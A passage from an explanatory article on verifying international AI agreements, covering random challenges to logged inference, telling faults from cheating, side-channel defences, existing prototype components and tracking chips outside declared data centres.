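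Confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form, and a verdict can be as short as a list of the challenged hashes. The verifier's computers could still be made to disagree deliberately, and the missing verdict would leak one bit of information. The parties would need to agree on how many missing verdicts to allow before they investigate.

### How much random challenges can reveal

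Random checks can tightly bound the share of recorded work that is in violation, as they can for a provider's logged answers. If 3,000 random challenges all pass and the check is perfect, that share is at most 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

Cankaya applies this to 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. With zero-knowledge proofs, which might one day replace the closed environment, 100 more chips could check about 11,000 requests a day. A day without failed checks would rule out violations in more than 0.028% of requests. Up to 4.8 million violations a day could still go undetected, and a state might need far fewer for a cyberattack or a propaganda campaign. The estimate also assumes that one chip can prove an answer of up to 2,048 tokens from a fairly small model in 803 seconds. Ong and colleagues cite what appears to be the same measurement, but as the time to prove a single token.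 If they are right, the plan would be far less practical.

Sampling works better against violations that continue. If an operator misuses one request in 10,000 and the verifier checks 1,000 a day, the chance of catching at least one misused request is about 10% on the first day but 95% over 30 days. Cankaya assumes that a state will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden, so one discovery would defeat its plan, but only if the verifier can show that what it found was cheating.

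### A fault or a lie

A challenge can fail in three ways:

- The operator can't produce the traffic, or the traffic doesn't match its hash. Cankaya counts this as an outright failure by the operator.
- The traffic matches, but running the model again gives a different answer. The operator may have lied about the work, recorded a setting wrongly or had a technical problem.
- The groups of computers disagree with one another. No verdict leaves the closed environment, and the disagreement starts an investigation.

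The second kind is the hardest to interpret. Repeating the calculation can expose a temporary fault in the closed environment, but not one in the original run. If the operator's chip made an error during that run, every correct repetition will differ from the record, just as it would if the operator had lied.

Random memory errors are unlikely to explain repeated mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 such errors per billion hours of a device's operation. At that rate, the example site would average fewer than one error over 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. Even if errors were a hundred times as common, a random sample of a few thousand requests would hardly ever include one. Software bugs and wrongly recorded settings are more plausible innocent causes, and they could affect many requests at once.

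Counting mismatches can help if the verifier knows how often honest operators produce them, but nobody knows that rate yet because nobody has run such a system. Suppose that one challenge in 10,000 fails at an honest site and that the verifier makes 1,000 challenges a day. An honest site would average three failures a month, and a site that also cheated on one request in 10,000 would average six. An honest site would reach six in about 8% of months, so six failures in a single month would be weak evidence of cheating. Over three months the cheating site would average 18 failures, which an honest site would reach only about 0.5% of the time.

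Cankaya warns that an agreement could break down if the operator can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, because it would then have little reason to fear discovery. False accusations would also soon end the agreement if the verifier treated every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya proposes testing the system first to learn what usually causes false alarms. Both sides would also agree in advance on a procedure in which the operator discloses more at each stage until the parties can attribute a mismatch to error or malice.

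The draft doesn't contain that procedure. Cankaya treats what an investigation would involve as out of scope and asks readers for ideas. Baker and colleagues list steps that could form part of one. The verifier could ask for clarification, investigate a specific question, demand more intrusive checks, have the operator pause some of its chips, or impose partial penalties. A rule for moving from one step to the next is still missing. The parties would have to decide how many unexplained mismatches justify a pause, who judges the operator's explanation, and what happens if the evidence remains inconclusive.

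Even proof of cheating may not show who was responsible. A cloud company's customer might have broken the rules without the company knowing, or the company might have broken them without its government knowing. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring companies and governments to report the violations they find. Failure to report would then suggest complicity, though a company might also fail to report a violation because it didn't notice it.

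### What exists so far

Nobody has built the whole system that Cankaya describes, but engineers have built or tested several parts that it could use:

| Part | Built or tested | Still only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps at stock exchanges and telecoms companies | Taps that commit to AI traffic and that rival states can check |
| Removing hidden signals from traffic | A prototype on a programmable switch | A version with fixed circuits |
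| Releasing only checked results | A prototype in which a simple device checks one processor | Rival states' computers checking one another |
| Exact re-running | An emulator tested on one small language model | Efficient re-running of large models |
| Checking for hidden data in memory | Early experiments on wiping memory | Telling from the network which server holds the data |
| AI inspectors | A demonstration that told training from inference | Inspectors that resist deliberate deception |

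Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. Engineers have built devices that measure a warhead and show inspectors only a pass or a fail. But according to Cankaya, after three decades of work, the only mutually trusted electronics they have built are extremely simple chips.

Exact re-running has to cover more than the model's answers. In Cankaya's design, the verifier should be able to use the inputs and the operator's declarations to explain almost all the data leaving the servers, because any unexplained data could carry the results of hidden work. However, much of the traffic is unrelated to AI models, and ordinary network software doesn't always split the same data into the same packets. Cankaya asks engineers how much of the traffic an operator could realistically make reproducible.

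Training is harder to monitor than inference. A group of a few hundred chips can answer requests with fairly little outside traffic, so a tap on its main connection is enough. But in a large training run, many groups exchange data at very high speed. The verifier would have to either treat the whole cluster as one unit or tap the faster links between groups, and engineers are still studying whether simple fibre splitters would work on those links.

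Cankaya expects states and companies to accept the system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and preferably less than 1%. Taps are useful only if nearly all data passes through them, and an operator might try to send some by radio or through power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that the parts needed to guard against this would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster. That estimate comes from a three-week literature survey, not a test on hardware, and it excludes the added cost of guards, inspections and the closed environment.

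### Chips outside the declared sites

None of these checks would find a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Satellite images can reveal new buildings, but AI data centres are hard to tell from other kinds, and an operator could split its work among many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking the chips instead of searching for the buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register the chips at the factory and later confirm that they are where their owners say.

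A small gap in the register could matter more than the 3% of unexplained time at the example site. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. If 1% of them went missing, those 15,000 to 20,000 chips could do 10²⁵ operations in two to three weeks at the speed assumed earlier.

Chips sold before an agreement are the hardest to track, because nobody registered them at the factory. Inspectors could try to trace them through their owners. Otherwise, the verifier would have to rely on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers among the people who build, supply and run hidden data centres.
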